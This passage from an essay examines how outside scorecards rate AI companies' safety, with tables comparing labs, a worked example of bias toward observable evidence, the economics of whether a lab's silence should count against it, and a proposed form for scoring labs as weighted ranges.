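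The other two scorecards rely more on judgement. AI Lab Watch (2025) weights its criteria by how important they are for safety and how much signal they provide, and its front page gives no rule for missing information. Including signal in the weights reintroduces observability bias, because a vital condition that outsiders can barely see will count for less. Risk assessment makes up 27% of the total and preparation for extreme security 12%, but readers can't tell how much of that difference is due to importance rather than signal.

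Stein-Perlman (2025), in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the scorecard as a collection of information. When a reader asked why it displayed so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing and he knew of no better substitute. Another reader asked what a score of 37% meant, which is hard to answer for any of these scorecards.

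For its index, the Future of Life Institute gave its evidence to seven experts, who graded nine companies in six domains. The experts chose their own weights within each domain, but the domains count equally, so sharing information counts as much as preparing for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The institute sets no rule for how to treat missing information, and admits that poor transparency is hard to tell from poor practice.

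It also sent each company a survey. Five companies answered, and they received the five highest overall scores, though the fifth beat the sixth by only 0.01 on a scale of about four points. More careful companies may be more willing to answer surveys. But the experts may also have given these five credit for facts that other companies did not disclose, and answering the survey was one of the index's 37 indicators.

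| What the scorecard judges | Evidence used | Highest and lowest scores | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Twelve frameworks, all older than Anthropic's 2026 rewrite | Anthropic 34%, OpenAI 33%; Cohere 8% | Scores 0% |
| White House commitments | Sixteen companies' public documents up to the end of 2024 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%; Apple 13% | Scores 0 |
| Disclosure | Information on 13 companies in 2025, partly from their own reports | IBM 95 out of 100; xAI and Midjourney 14 | Earns no point |
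| Preparation for extreme risks | Public information on seven companies up to July 2025 | Anthropic 27%, Google DeepMind 21%; DeepSeek 1% | No stated rule |
| Safety practice in general | Public information and a survey on nine companies, up to 3 June 2026 | Anthropic C+, OpenAI C; Mistral F | Left to the experts |

The rankings depend a good deal on what the judges looked at. Meta's safety framework scores 21% and Google DeepMind's 20%, because Meta made more explicit commitments. On AI Lab Watch, which also counts research and testing, Google DeepMind leads Meta by 21% to 5%.

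Anthropic does well on most of the scorecards, but the scorecards are not independent evidence because they draw on many of the same public documents. The Future of Life Institute also used SaferAI's indicators for one domain and some of AI Lab Watch's research for another.

### Two labs and ten conditions

Suppose there are ten equally important conditions, and outsiders can check six of them but not the other four. Lab A meets all six visible conditions and one hidden one. Lab B meets four visible conditions and all four hidden ones.

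| Way of scoring | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Visible conditions only | 100% | 67% |
| Hidden conditions count as failures | 60% | 40% |
| Lowest and highest possible scores | 60% to 100% | 40% to 80% |
| True score | 70% | 80% |

An outsider who ignores the hidden conditions, or counts them as failures, will rank the labs in the wrong order. An accurate verdict gives each lab a range, from the result if it meets none of the hidden conditions to the result if it meets all of them. Because the two ranges overlap, the evidence doesn't determine which lab is better.

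The visible conditions are still informative. Lab B can be ahead only if it meets at least three more hidden conditions than lab A. If each lab had an independent 50% chance of meeting each hidden condition, A would be ahead 86% of the time and B 4%, and they would tie otherwise. But these odds assume that A did not neglect the hidden conditions to achieve its perfect visible record. If it did, and A has only a 25% chance of meeting each hidden condition while B has a 75% chance, B is ahead 37% of the time and A 32%.

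The ranges widen if the hidden conditions matter more. If each counts double, lab A could score from 43% to 100%, and lab B from 29% to 86%. Their true scores would be 57% and 86%, so the visible conditions would be an even worse guide.

Strict ranges can be too cautious to be useful. In the White House study, OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators and Apple met four. If a company may have kept its promise wherever it scored zero, OpenAI's range is 83% to 100% and Apple's is 13% to 100%. Few people would believe that Apple's record is as likely to be near 100% as near 13%. To narrow the range, an outsider has to decide how to interpret a company's silence.

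### Whether silence should count against a lab

Two economics papers from 1981, one by Sanford Grossman and one by Paul Milgrom, explain why silence might be a very bad sign. Suppose each lab's security deserves a grade from 1 to 5, each grade is equally common, and a lab can publish proof of its grade but can't fake it. If every lab kept quiet, outsiders would assume each deserved the average grade, 3. Labs with a 4 or a 5 would therefore publish. The average grade among the silent labs would then be 2, so labs with a 3 would publish as well. That would lower the average to 1.5, labs with a 2 would publish, and only labs with a 1 would stay silent. Economists call this unravelling.

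The argument assumes that publishing does a lab no harm and that outsiders know the lab has evidence to publish. Suppose instead that publishing harms a lab as much as losing 1.2 grades would, because details of its defences would help thieves. Labs with a 4 or a 5 would still publish. A lab with a 3 would stay silent, because publishing would leave it with the equivalent of a 1.8, while outsiders assume a silent lab is a 2. Outsiders could then no longer tell whether a silent lab was mediocre or terrible.

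Labs have honest reasons for some secrecy, including security and protecting trade secrets, though trade secrecy is a weaker excuse when the secret concerns a danger to other people. *What AI companies should do* adds that some measures for controlling untrustworthy models work better if even their existence is secret.

A lab's silence about a condition should count against it more if a lab that met the condition would be likely to say so. Suppose an outsider thinks a lab is as likely to meet a condition as not, and that a lab that doesn't meet it will always be silent. Almost any lab with a good whistleblowing policy could publish it safely, so perhaps only 10% of labs with one would stay silent. Silence should then lower the outsider's confidence from 50% to 9%. But if 80% of labs with excellent security would keep the details secret, silence about security should lower it only to 44%.

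Outsiders can estimate these probabilities by checking whether other labs have published the same thing without obvious harm. Wang and colleagues looked for three practices for protecting model weights and found that at least one company had documented each. Anthropic, for example, had disclosed that it had a programme for detecting insider threats. Another lab would probably not help thieves by disclosing that it had one too, so silence about whether a programme exists should count for more than silence about how it works.

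It also matters whether anyone has asked, because a lab that has never discussed a subject may not have thought that outsiders cared, while one that refuses to answer a direct question has chosen to withhold the answer. If the lab says the answer is too sensitive to publish, outsiders can ask it to show the evidence to an independent auditor. Sensitivity is a weaker excuse if the lab refuses that too.

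### The case for judging labs on what is visible

Some people will reply that outsiders should concentrate on visible conditions because nobody can enforce the others. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates the framework it published, but no court could fine a lab for privately caring too little about safety. Campaigners who demanded sincerity would also have no way to tell whether they had succeeded.

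Pressure on visible conditions can also achieve a lot. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company could score 54% by adopting the best practice found among the twelve companies for each criterion. The median score was 18%, so most companies could greatly improve their frameworks by copying one another. Scorecards can also bring hidden information into view. Wan and colleagues report that companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 2024 index's 100 items when asked to submit reports for it.

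There are good reasons for laws and campaigns to include conditions that outsiders can verify, but being verifiable doesn't make a condition more important to a lab's safety. A legislator who can enforce only six of ten conditions should enforce those six and still tell the public that it is unknown whether the lab meets the other four. Otherwise, a lab that obeys the law may get a reputation for safety that it hasn't earned.

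Enforcement can also worsen the problem that Holmström and Milgrom described. A $1 million fine probably won't distort a large lab's priorities much, since Anthropic earned that amount about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. But a fine large enough to worry a lab might lead it to move staff to compliance from safety work that outsiders can't see. Legislators who raise the penalties for visible failures should therefore also give evaluators more access, so that neglecting the less visible work becomes riskier too.

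### A form for the verdict

An outsider can guard against observability bias by filling in a form in a fixed order:

1. List the conditions and divide 100 points among them according to how much each matters for safety. Do this before looking at the evidence, since it is tempting to give more points to whatever turns out to be well documented.
2. Mark any condition so important that failing it would settle the verdict. An average can hide such a failure, because a lab could make up for the theft of its most dangerous model with excellent reports.
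3. Grade each condition as public, access-dependent or unconfirmable.
4. Give each condition the lowest and highest scores that the evidence reasonably allows, and write down what any silence was taken to mean.
5. Multiply these scores by the weights and add them up to get a range for the lab.
6. Date the evidence for each condition, and set a date for looking again.

Here is a form for an imaginary lab, shortened to five conditions.

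| Condition | Weight | Grade | Lowest and highest score | Points | Evidence up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its security would stop most state-backed thieves | 30 | Access-dependent | 20% to 70% | 6 to 21 | June 2026 |
| It would stop at great cost | 25 | Unconfirmable until tried | 0% to 100% | 0 to 25 | None |
| It tests models before its staff use them widely | 20 | Access-dependent | 60% to 90% | 12 to 18 | September 2026 |
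| It lobbies for the rules it supports in public | 15 | Partly public | 40% to 80% | 6 to 12 | October 2026 |
| It publishes safety test results with every major release | 10 | Public | 100% | 10 | November 2026 |

The lab scores between 34 and 86 out of 100. It would have scored 100 if the outsider had counted only the public condition. Someone who has to make a decision now, such as whether to accept a job there, can add a best guess within the range, as long as they label it as a guess.

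The form also helps identify which evidence to look for next. Of the 52 points between the lowest and highest scores, 25 come from uncertainty about whether the lab would stop at great cost, which nobody can resolve yet. Another 15 come from uncertainty about its security, so a good outside test of the lab's defences would narrow the range more than further work on lobbying or testing. Checking further that the lab publishes safety reports wouldn't narrow it at all.

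Two people who reach different verdicts can compare their forms line by line. If their weights differ, they disagree about what matters for safety, and more facts about the lab may not help. If their weights match but their ranges differ, one of them may know something the other doesn't, or they may have interpreted the lab's failure to disclose something differently.
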